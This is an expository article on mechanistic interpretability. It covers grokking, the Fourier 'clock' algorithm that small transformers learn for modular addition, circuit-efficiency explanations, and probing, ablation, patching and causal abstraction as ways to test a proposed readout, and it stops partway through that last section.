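# Extracting learned algorithms from trained neural networks, and whether the methods work on reinforcement learning policies and controllers

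## What it means to say that a network has learned an algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training program changes these numbers a little at a time until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. The resulting network often does its task well by a procedure that no person wrote. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such procedures. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. The field has had its most complete successes with small networks that do arithmetic. Many of the networks that people would most like to understand play games, steer robots or hold a machine steady, and it is much less clear whether the same methods work on them.

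### Networks and training

The basic unit of a network, the artificial neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. A neuron's output is called its activation, and it depends on the input to the network. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

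Training requires examples paired with the right answers. It also requires a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. For each weight, the training program works out which direction of change would lower the loss, moves the weight slightly that way, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Accuracy on the training examples measures how well the network fits them. Researchers also measure accuracy on test examples (many papers call them validation examples), which they keep out of training, to check whether the fit extends to new examples.

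The transformer, one of two designs that recur in this subject, is the design behind current language models. It works on a sequence of tokens, which can be words, digits or other symbols, and first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector. An attention layer then moves information between positions. It compares the vector at one position with the vectors at all positions, converts the results into proportions, and outputs a sum of the vectors weighted by those proportions (*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, 2025). Attention layers alternate with ordinary layers of neurons, which treat each position separately, and a last step turns the final vector into a score for each possible answer.

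A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory called the hidden state. At each step, the hidden layer receives the current input and its own output from the previous step. *The algebra and the geometry aspect of Deep learning* (2025) treats this loop as the defining feature of the design. The hidden state is computed as h<sub>t</sub> = tanh(W x<sub>t</sub> + U h<sub>t−1</sub> + b), where x<sub>t</sub> is the input at step t, h<sub>t</sub> is the hidden state, W, U and b hold the trained weights, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The same weights apply at every step, so any information the network retains about earlier inputs must be in h.

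### Functions and algorithms

Knowing what a network computes does not tell us how the network does so, as addition on a clock face shows. Modulo 12, numbers wrap round after 11, so 9 + 5 gives 2. The function only specifies the answer to each of the 144 possible sums, and different algorithms can produce those answers. A lookup table stores all 144 answers and fetches the one in row 9, column 5. Repeated counting starts at 9 and moves on one place five times: 10, 11, 0, 1, 2. A rotation turns each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour, and adds the angles. For 9 + 5, it adds 270 and 150 degrees to get 420, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

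No list of questions and answers could tell these procedures apart, because they agree on all 144. What differs is the working. Counting keeps a running total and a tally of the steps left, and it takes longer when the second number is larger. The rotation keeps angles and takes the same few steps for every pair, and the table has no intermediate quantities at all. The procedures also break differently. Overwrite one cell of the table and one sum goes wrong; push the summed angle on by 30 degrees and every answer comes out one too high. (Networks trained on modular addition often turn out to use a relative of the rotation.)

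The neuroscientist David Marr drew this distinction in 1982, when he separated three levels of analysis for an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, recall his example of an adding machine. Addition is the problem the machine solves. The choice of Arabic, Roman or binary numerals belongs to the level of the algorithm, as does the procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying.

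Researchers have all of the bottom level of a trained network, since they can print every weight, and they usually know the problem because they chose it. They lack the middle level, the algorithm. In older AI systems, programmers wrote the rules themselves. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that a large language model's algorithms instead come out of training and have no obvious location in the network.

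Calling the whole sequence of multiplications from input to output the algorithm explains nothing about a particular network, because the same description fits every network. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, rightly regard this as a trivial use of Marr's levels. A useful description has to be shorter than the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tie explanation to compression for this reason, though they add that not every compression explains (a zip file is no easier to understand than the original). By this standard, a network that has only memorised a table has an algorithm, but not one much worth looking for, because a full description of it would be about as long as the table. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the whole field depends on the conjecture that networks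 which generalise have algorithms people can understand.

### What a readout has to supply

A readout is a description of a learned algorithm that ties it to the parts of the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) require it to identify both the algorithm and where in the network it sits. That location is usually a circuit, the subset of parts and connections that produces the behaviour in question. For the claim that a network adds modulo 12 by rotation, a readout would have to name the variables (the angle of each input and the angle of their sum), the neurons or combinations of neurons that hold each one, the steps that lead from one variable to the next, and the order in which the layers carry out those steps.

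Méloux and colleagues give the condition such a claim must meet. A researcher can take the network's activations partway through a run, translate them into the algorithm's variables, and compute the next step by hand, or can run the network to its next stage and translate the activations there. Both methods must give the same value. If the algorithm adds angles and the early activations translate to 270 and 150 degrees, the later ones must translate to 60. If they translate to 90, the readout is wrong about that step, even if the network's final answer is correct.

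Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate values also match. The lookup table for clock addition would be behaviourally faithful to a network that adds by rotation, but it would misdescribe how that network computes the answer.

Most of the evidence comes from probes, ablation and activation patching. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some quantity, such as an angle or a position on a board, from a network's activations. Ablation removes or overwrites part of the computation, and activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Researchers use both to see what changes in the output. The tools differ in the strength of the evidence they provide. A successful probe establishes that information is present,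 but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the network may not use it.

### Memorising, generalising and grokking

A network can answer all its training examples correctly either by storing each answer or by learning a rule that produces them. Training accuracy is the same in both cases, but test accuracy differs because a stored answer doesn't help with a question that wasn't in the training data.

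Engineers usually stop training a network when its performance on test examples stops improving. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, a member of an OpenAI team went on holiday and forgot to stop a run, and the team later found that the network had become accurate on examples it had never trained on. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect after the novelist Robert Heinlein's word for complete understanding.

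The networks were two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights, trained to fill the gaps in small arithmetic tables. In the best-known example, the operation is division modulo 97, where x/y means the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. The full table has 97 × 96, or 9,312, entries, and the network trained on half of them. It received each number as a separate symbol with no digits or size, so it could learn structure such as 5 coming after 4 only from the pattern of the table. Under this encoding, division of non-zero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed.

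Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table hardly improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. Grokking is generalisation that, as here, comes long after a network has fitted its training examples. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against using the word for every late improvement in a test curve, because the length of the delay defines the phenomenon. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) separates fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy, and notes that the gaps between these events can have different causes even when the curves look similar.

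Power and colleagues found the effect typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. On another of their tables, which combines rearrangements of five objects, the network needed 40 to 50% more training time for each 1% of the data they removed, when it trained on 25 to 30% of the table. Weight decay (a steady pull on all weights towards zero during training) more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other adjustments they tried. It is not essential, though, since the million-step run on division used none.

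Researchers are still studying why the delay occurs. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats it as a race between memorisation and generalisation. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss vary with the overall size of the weights. Using this explanation, they produced the delay on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic.

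### Why researchers start with these networks

The delay matters less for extracting an algorithm than the setting in which it appears, where every possible input and its correct answer are known. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) shows that when a task has only a hundred or so possible inputs, one can compute the best test accuracy that any learner could reach from a given set of training examples. In addition modulo 10, leaving out every sum that has one particular number in one of the two positions lowers that maximum from 100% to 71%, because nothing in training shows what the missing symbol stands for, so a network that stops at 71% has learned all it could from its training examples.

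Small networks are also easier to study. Ootani's smallest transformers have about 12,000 weights, few enough that a researcher can inspect every neuron on every possible input rather than a sample. Training takes minutes, so researchers can repeat it many times instead of relying on a single run, whose outcome can depend on small details. In 16 to 19% of runs, changing only how the hardware handles rounding changed whether the network grokked, though the overall rate of grokking stayed the same.

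Researchers can also cleanly separate memorising from learning a rule by comparing one network when it has only memorised and when it has generalised, with training accuracy near 100% both times. Networks that only memorise can serve as controls. On the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, for example, the networks of Power and colleagues never generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. In another experiment, Power and colleagues gave some training examples random wrong answers. The networks learned those answers too, and up to about 1,000 of them did little harm to test accuracy, which suggests that one network can hold both a rule and a list of exceptions.

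Networks trained on modular arithmetic are far from the networks that people use. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of the tasks networks now perform. Ootani partly answers this objection with the finding that the computed ceilings held, and a measure of the task's difficulty still predicted the delay, in transformers of up to 50 million weights. But these results are about when a network generalises. They don't show whether the larger network uses the same algorithm, and Ootani acknowledges that it might use a different one.

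### Policies, rewards and feedback

A network that does modular addition is finished once it gives an answer, but a policy keeps acting. A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on what an agent, such as a game player or a robot, observes. It may or may not be a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with rewards instead of a list of right answers. When the policy acts, its surroundings change, and the reward is a number that scores the result. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes the reward as R(x, u), a function of the state x of the surroundings and the action u, and distinguishes it from value, which measures how well things will go in the long run. A chess move that gives up a piece may bring no immediate reward and still have high value. Because rewards can come late, it is hard to work out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later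 success. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* considers this the hardest problem.

Some training methods also learn a model that predicts how the environment will respond to an action, and use it to decide what to do. Model-free reinforcement learning trains the policy from reward alone, with no model of the environment or planning procedure supplied. The term "model-free" describes the training, so a network might still develop something like a model or a planning procedure because that helped it earn reward. Only examining the network's internals could settle whether it had.

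In engineering, a controller is a policy, learned or designed, for making a physical system behave as intended, usually by keeping some quantity near a target. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. A system in which the controller's outputs affect its later inputs is called a closed loop. Modular addition is not a closed loop, because the answer to 9 + 5 has no effect on which sum comes next. In a closed loop, an ablation that changes a single action can change everything the controller observes from then on, and a researcher who compares the ablated run with the intact one is soon comparing responses to different inputs.

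## Reading the algorithm out of a network trained on modular addition

Researchers have read a learned algorithm out of a network more completely for modular addition than for almost any other task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a small transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. They found that it turns numbers into angles and adds them, like rotations on a clock face, at five different frequencies at once. They then used this finding to trace what had changed inside the network during the long delay before it generalised.

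### The network and its training

The network receives three tokens: two numbers, a and b, and an equals sign. Each number is between 0 and 112. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

The transformer had one attention layer followed by one layer of 512 neurons. Its embedding, the table that replaces each token with a vector, held 128 numbers per token. The attention layer had four heads, copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel with separate weights. Each epoch, or full pass through the training set, was a single update. The run lasted 40,000 epochs with strong weight decay. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

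### From numbers to angles to answers

Nanda and colleagues began with the embedding. Each of its 128 dimensions has one value for each token from 0 to 112, which gives a sequence of 113 numbers. A Fourier transform rewrites this sequence as a sum of waves, each completing a whole number of cycles, k, over the range, and gives the size of each wave. There are 56 distinct frequencies, because at whole-number points a wave with k cycles carries the same information as one with 113 − k cycles. A table of arbitrary values would contain some of all 56, but the researchers found only six of substantial size. The later layers made significant use of five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers named the key frequencies.

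For each key frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, a, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second, b. A cosine and a sine together fix a point on a circle, so each number has an angle. When k = 14, for example, adding 1 to a number moves its point 14/113 of the way around the circle.

The network next needs the angle of the sum. The angle-addition identities from school trigonometry give it:

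cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Every term on the right multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Adding the two embeddings together cannot produce such products, but attention can. At the equals sign, each head divides its attention between the two numbers, with a proportion A on a and almost all of the rest, 1 − A, on b. Nanda and colleagues found that A follows a single frequency in each head. It is close to ½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), plus a similar term in sines, where α is a constant, and this formula accounts for 98 to 99% of its variation. Suppose the head reads cos(wa) at one position and cos(wb) at the other. Its output is then

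A cos(wa) + (1 − A) cos(wb) = ½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²

and the square, multiplied out, contains −2α cos(wa) cos(wb), which is one of the products the identities require.

Two of the four heads work like this, one at k = 35 and the other at k = 52. The other two have almost opposite attention patterns and almost identical contents, so their products cancel and together they amplify the embedded waves. Nanda and colleagues guess that this amplification compensates for weight decay, which kept the embedding small. Products at the other frequencies presumably come from the layer of neurons, whose non-linear function also mixes a with b.

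The last step gives a score to each candidate answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the weights can store them. The score is then a weighted sum of two quantities that the neurons already hold. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1. Both cases give the same cosine, so wrapping round needs no separate step, just as on the clock face.

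A smaller case shows the arithmetic. Take addition modulo 7 with a = 4, b = 5 and k = 1. The sum is 9, which wraps round to 2. One step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, which places 4 at 205.7 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. Their cosines are −0.901 and −0.223, and their sines are −0.434 and −0.975. The identities give −0.223 for the cosine of the summed angle and 0.975 for its sine. The candidate c = 2 has this same cosine and sine, so its score is (−0.223)² + 0.975², or 1. The candidate c = 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and its score comes to 0.62. The full set of scores is:

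| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

### Why the network uses several frequencies

Modulo 7, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Modulo 113 with k = 1, the neighbouring answers are only 1/113 of a turn away, so they score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, and the margin is about 0.0015. Changing k doesn't improve the margin, because 113 is prime and a different frequency only changes which wrong answers come close. With k = 14, for example, eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 and one wrong by 16 scores 0.994.

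Adding waves of different frequencies solves the problem, because their near misses fall in different places. For an answer wrong by 8, the wave with k = 35 gives −0.990, which almost exactly cancels the 0.998 from k = 14. For an answer wrong by 16, k = 35 gives 0.96, which helps little, but k = 52 gives −0.65. If all five key frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.59.

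The size of the margin matters because the ratio between the probabilities of two answers is e raised to the difference between their scores. Making the right answer a thousand times as probable as the next most probable answer takes a difference of about 6.9. Reaching that difference would mean multiplying a single wave by about 4,500, but the five together by less than 3. Larger scores generally require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes, so a solution with several frequencies incurs a much smaller penalty.

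### How well the readout fits

Periodic patterns in an embedding suggest that the network adds angles, but they don't establish it. Better evidence comes from the weights from the neurons to the scores, a 113 × 512 table. Nanda and colleagues could rebuild this table from ten patterns, a cosine and a sine in c for each key frequency, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of its size. Each pattern picks out a weighted combination of neurons that, given how the scores are read out, should hold cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)).

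They computed the value of each combination for every pair of inputs. For the cosine at k = 14, the two largest terms were 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) and −43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb). These closely match the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), where the two products have equal sizes and opposite signs. In each of the ten combinations, a single cosine or sine of w(a + b) accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation. This is the most direct evidence for the middle step of the algorithm because it shows that the activations contain the sum's angle before the network produces an answer.

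Individual neurons also fit the description. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made from sines and cosines of one frequency, and products of two of them, accounted for more than 85% of the neuron's variation. A weighted sum of five cosines, each a function of a + b − c, accounted for 95% of the variation in all 1.4 million output scores.

Nanda and colleagues then altered the network and measured its loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Giving all 113 possible answers equal probability produces a loss of about 4.7.

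| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only the ten combinations of neurons | 5.27 |
| Remove every frequency except the key ones from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the scores with the five fitted cosines | 0.00000005 |

Removing the parts of the network named in the readout made it perform worse than random guessing, while removing nearly everything else improved it slightly. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, but deleting any other frequency did no harm. A hidden lookup table could not easily produce this pattern, because there is no reason for stored answers to depend on those five frequencies.

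The fit is still approximate, and the formulas describe 79 of the neurons poorly. The readout also leaves out a connection that carries information past the layer of neurons. Cutting this connection roughly tripled or quadrupled the loss, but the loss was tiny to begin with and accuracy did not change. These measurements do not prove that the network is accurate, and a proof requires different methods.

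Four more runs with new random starting weights produced the same algorithm with different frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one run and 40, 44 and 53 in another. Networks with two layers and networks trained modulo 53 or 109 also learned it. Nanda and colleagues found some version of it in every network that generalised after training with weight decay. The fit was looser in networks trained without weight decay but with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In the runs with the least dropout, the cosines accounted for only 71 to 74% of the variation in the scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that later researchers named the algorithm the "clock" and found networks that solve the task with a different one, the "pizza".

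### Following the algorithm through training

Test accuracy barely changes during the delay, so tracking it reveals little about what happens in that period. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how much copies saved earlier in training already relied on them. They called such measurements progress measures and used the ablations to define two.

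Restricted loss is the loss when the scores keep only the key frequencies and a constant. It falls as the generalising algorithm improves, even if other parts of the network are making its answers worse. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed and the rest are kept. Removing a few frequencies should hardly affect a network that relies on memorised answers, because those should be spread thinly over all frequencies, but it should make a network that adds angles much worse.

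The two measures divide the run into three phases. The first, memorisation, lasts 1,400 epochs. During this phase the network fits its training examples without using the key frequencies, so training loss and excluded loss fall together while restricted loss stays high.

Circuit formation lasts from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400. Training and test loss stay flat while excluded loss rises steadily, so the network depends more and more on the key frequencies for examples it had already memorised. Restricted loss and the sum of the squared weights begin to fall.

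During the cleanup phase, from epoch 9,400 to about 14,000, test loss suddenly drops. The sum of the squared weights falls sharply, and the embedding concentrates on fewer frequencies. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay is removing the memorised answers, which had been adding wrong scores on pairs outside the training set. The network has therefore built the algorithm that lowers test loss before the sudden drop begins. All five runs with this set-up finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases began at different times.

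These measures are limited because calculating them requires the key frequencies of the finished network. One can avoid this by computing excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and taking the largest, and Nanda and colleagues report that the resulting curves look much the same. Even then, the measures are specific to this task and do not predict when the jump will come. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) extends the approach to other modular operations, many of which have no known formula. It tracks how few frequencies dominate the weights, which works well for addition, and how close each frequency is to a pure sine or a pure cosine, which works better for multiplication.

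### The circuit-efficiency account

The phases describe what changes, but not why a network that already fits its training data changes at all. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) first presented the analysis online, where a reader asked why training strengthens a generalising circuit while it still works too poorly to replace memorised answers and weight decay penalises every weight in it. Nanda replied that the excluded loss clearly showed the gradual change, and that memorising weights probably shrank at the same time, but that he had not looked deeply enough to be confident.

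Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed an answer in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Even after accuracy is perfect, the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, so training keeps raising the right answer's score. This takes larger weights, while weight decay shrinks them. They call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces equally large scores from smaller weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, training can lower the total penalty by moving weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one, without reducing training accuracy along the way.

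Grokking then needs three conditions: the network must have both a circuit that memorises and one that generalises, the generalising circuit must be more efficient, and it must be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which both circuits were fixed lookup tables and training could only adjust the weight on each. With all three conditions in place, test loss fell later than training loss. When they made the generalising table less efficient than the memorising one, test loss never fell. When both tables could be learned equally fast, test loss fell at the same time as training loss. The simulation shows only that these conditions are enough to produce this delayed fall in test loss, because Varma and colleagues set the circuits and their efficiencies by hand.

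The theory can be tested by varying the size of the training set. A memorising circuit must store each new example, so its efficiency should fall as the set grows, whereas a circuit that adds angles handles new pairs with the weights it already has. Memorising should therefore be more efficient for small training sets and generalising more efficient for large ones, with a critical size in between where the two are equally efficient.

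To test the claim about efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They produced pure memorisers by training on random answers. For pure generalisers, they trained on large sets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the scores came from cosines of the expected form. As predicted, memorisers needed larger weights to reach a given score when they had more examples to store, and generalisers did not. Efficiency varied considerably between runs, perhaps because some sets of key frequencies work better than others, and the most efficient memorisers were more efficient than some of the generalisers.

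The theory also implies that grokking should be reversible. If a network that has generalised continues training on a set below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising. Varma and colleagues trained networks on every pair and then on small subsets of the same pairs. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy collapsed from 100% to almost zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they named ungrokking. The subsets contained no new examples, so new data can't have caused the collapse. It came at the same size whatever the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because that strength doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient. Most of the nine other tasks gave similar results.

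When the training set is near the critical size, the two circuits might balance, and test accuracy would then rise late and only partway. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six clearly ended this way, one at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising completely. The theory allows partial generalisation but doesn't require it, so this result supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does.

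Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical dataset size is too simple. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached roughly the same partial accuracy as networks that had ungrokked on 800 to 1,000, so accuracy depends on the starting point as well as the data. Their account also does not explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn. Its largest gap is that it depends on weight decay, whereas Power and colleagues saw grokking without any. Varma and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that gradient descent itself tends towards efficient solutions, though less strongly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is slower and harder to produce.

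### What experiments in 2026 add

Much of the recent work is about whether shrinking weights determine the length of the delay between memorisation and generalisation. In the simplest account, weight decay multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each step, and the network generalises once its weights have shrunk from the size typical of memorising to the size typical of the generalising solution. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sizes, and it halves if either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) derived a law of this form in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* and compared it with 293 training runs. The delay varied with weight decay, learning rate and the ratio of sizes largely as the law predicts. On a different task, where the weights ended up larger than they had been at memorisation,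 there was no delay in any of 15 runs. Forecasts made at the moment of memorisation were off by 35% on average, so the law describes the overall trend better than it predicts individual runs.

A correlation between weight size and the time to generalise could have some third cause. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) therefore describes an intervention that rescales the weights after each training step, holding their norm (overall size) at a chosen multiple of the value at which the undisturbed network generalised. The altered and unaltered runs share the same starting weights and training examples. According to Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, the time to generalise grew exponentially with that multiple, with a coefficient of about 7.5. Raising the multiple by 0.1 would thus roughly double the time.

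*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) is consistent with this. Networks using either of two non-linear functions generalised at nearly the same average weight size, but one kind reached that size 6.9 times sooner. The study also found that only a narrow range of weight decay works well. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps the boundaries with 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23. In its examples, a network with weak weight decay memorised and stayed there, one with several times more grokked, and one with about ten times more than that fitted the training data and then lost the fit. These networks were simpler than transformers and were trained with plain gradient descent. Truong and colleagues had found that plain gradient descent failed at settings where AdamW, the more elaborate training method that Nanda and colleagues used, reliably produced grokking. That failure seems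 to depend on the settings and the network, rather than being a general rule about the method.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests the role of weight decay more directly by comparing ordinary gradient training with rules that adjust weights using cruder signals. Under several of the cruder rules, networks fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. The proposed explanation is that once a network fits its data, weight decay can remove any weight that has no effect on the training answers, unless the learning rule keeps restoring it. Consistent with this, the runs that grokked ended training with less of this leftover weight than those that did not, with no overlap across nine configurations.

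Howe's own experiments show that weight size alone doesn't explain whether a network generalises. He trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with an extra loss term that rewards the network for giving similar internal vectors to examples in the same group. He varied only the groups. When pairs were grouped by their sum, 22 of 30 runs generalised within 50,000 epochs. When they were grouped by their difference, a − b, 14 of 15 did, and with random groups, none of 20 did. Grouping by difference is the wrong task, but it requires the same sines and cosines of a and b as addition, whereas random groups can only be memorised.

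The extra term also doubled or tripled the norm of the weights, which could have been the real cause. To test this, Howe forced ordinary training runs to follow the same norms step by step, and none of the 15 runs generalised. So large weights block generalisation in ordinary training, but a network pushed to form the right periodic features can generalise despite them. This suggests that the generalising circuit is slow because its features take time to form, which bears on the question Varma and colleagues left open.

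Howe also claims that grouping by the correct sum speeds up grokking, but the evidence for this is weaker. The fastest run took 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for its counterpart under ordinary training, but the median run was slower than ordinary training at two of the three strengths he tried. The speed-up was reliable only when he also kept the norm of the weights low. All ten runs then generalised, at a median of 8.6 times the ordinary speed. These results come from one task and one small network.

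*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* shows that delayed generalization can occur without weight decay. In its exactly solvable model, one weak feature always gives the right answer, while hundreds of irrelevant features happen to fit the training examples. The network fits the irrelevant features quickly but learns the useful one slowly because its signal is faint, and this alone produces a delay. Too much weight decay prevents the network from ever reaching the target accuracy. The model doesn't do modular addition, so this result doesn't establish what causes the delay there. Rounding errors may also explain some failures to grok without weight decay. Scores can grow so large that the computer's arithmetic breaks down and learning stops. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) notes that a more stable way of calculating probabilities fixes this.

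For networks like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, there is good evidence that circuit efficiency contributes to delayed generalisation, though it is one cause among several. Ungrokking is hard to explain without it, and the results of interventions on weight size are consistent with it.

### Nanda's later view

Nanda later posted a self-review of the work beneath the original article. He was proud of the work, and thought its main contribution was to prove that reverse-engineering a trained network is possible at all, because the algorithm was non-trivial and unexpected and the evidence for it was detailed. He considered the specific algorithm and the explanation of grokking much less interesting, and thought people overrated both. He added that some details of even this small network remained unexplained.

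One of his reasons is that the techniques depended on the task. Fourier transforms worked because modular addition is periodic, and he did not expect them to be much use on real models, except perhaps for finding how language models add. He also thought people underestimated how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model. Varma and colleagues are cautious about their own theory for a related reason. Modular addition has two clearly separated kinds of circuit, while a language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and these probably differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they are learned.

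Nanda also objected to treating grokking as a guide to how language models learn. He described it as "a fragile and transitionary state" that appears only when the settings are just right and the network sees the same data many times. In his own experiments with addition modulo 113, training on 60% or more of the pairs removed the delay before generalisation, and training on 20% or less prevented generalisation within 40,000 epochs. He and his colleagues could not produce a delay with addition modulo 401, because networks either generalised immediately or never did. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) similarly concludes from the wider literature that grokking occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets, and that attempts to observe it in its standard form in realistic settings had failed.

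By the time of the self-review, Nanda thought researchers had little left to prove by further work on algorithmic tasks, unless a task captured some property of real models that they cared about. He has since moved his team at Google DeepMind away from trying to understand models completely. In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he argued for judging interpretability methods by how well they do on measurable tasks tied to concrete safety goals, partly because simple methods had sometimes worked better than elaborate ones.

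## How a proposed readout is tested

A network's correct outputs cannot confirm a proposed readout of its algorithm, so researchers use other tests. The weakest is probing, and the strongest is calculating the network's accuracy from the readout itself. No single test is sufficient, and a weak test sometimes catches an error that a stronger one misses.

### From probes to causal abstraction

A successful probe shows only that a network contains the information, not that the network uses it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes adding one neuron to a middle layer of a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The neuron's value is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe on that layer can read gender perfectly from this neuron, but the neuron has no outgoing connections, so adding it doesn't change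 the model's outputs.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a part by disabling it, for example by setting a neuron to zero. If nothing changes, the neuron may be idle, but language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. If performance drops, the part matters for something, but the drop doesn't show what the part holds, just as cutting a calculator's power stops it from adding even though the battery does no arithmetic.

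Activation patching replaces an activation with its value on another input, rather than with zero. Suppose a researcher copies some activations from a run on a sentence about "keys" into a run on a sentence about a "key", and the model switches from "is" to "are". The copied activations then carry something that differs between the two sentences and affects the verb. General damage to the network would be unlikely to cause such a specific change. Patching tests a whole algorithm only if the researcher predicts what each swap should do.

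Causal abstraction makes the same swap in the proposed algorithm and in the network, and uses the algorithm's output to predict the network's. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task with four inputs, x₁ to x₄. The answer is yes if x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, or if neither pair matches. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second pair, and it answers yes if the two variables are equal. In the paper's small hand-built network, two neurons hold max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are equal only when the first pair matches. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair.

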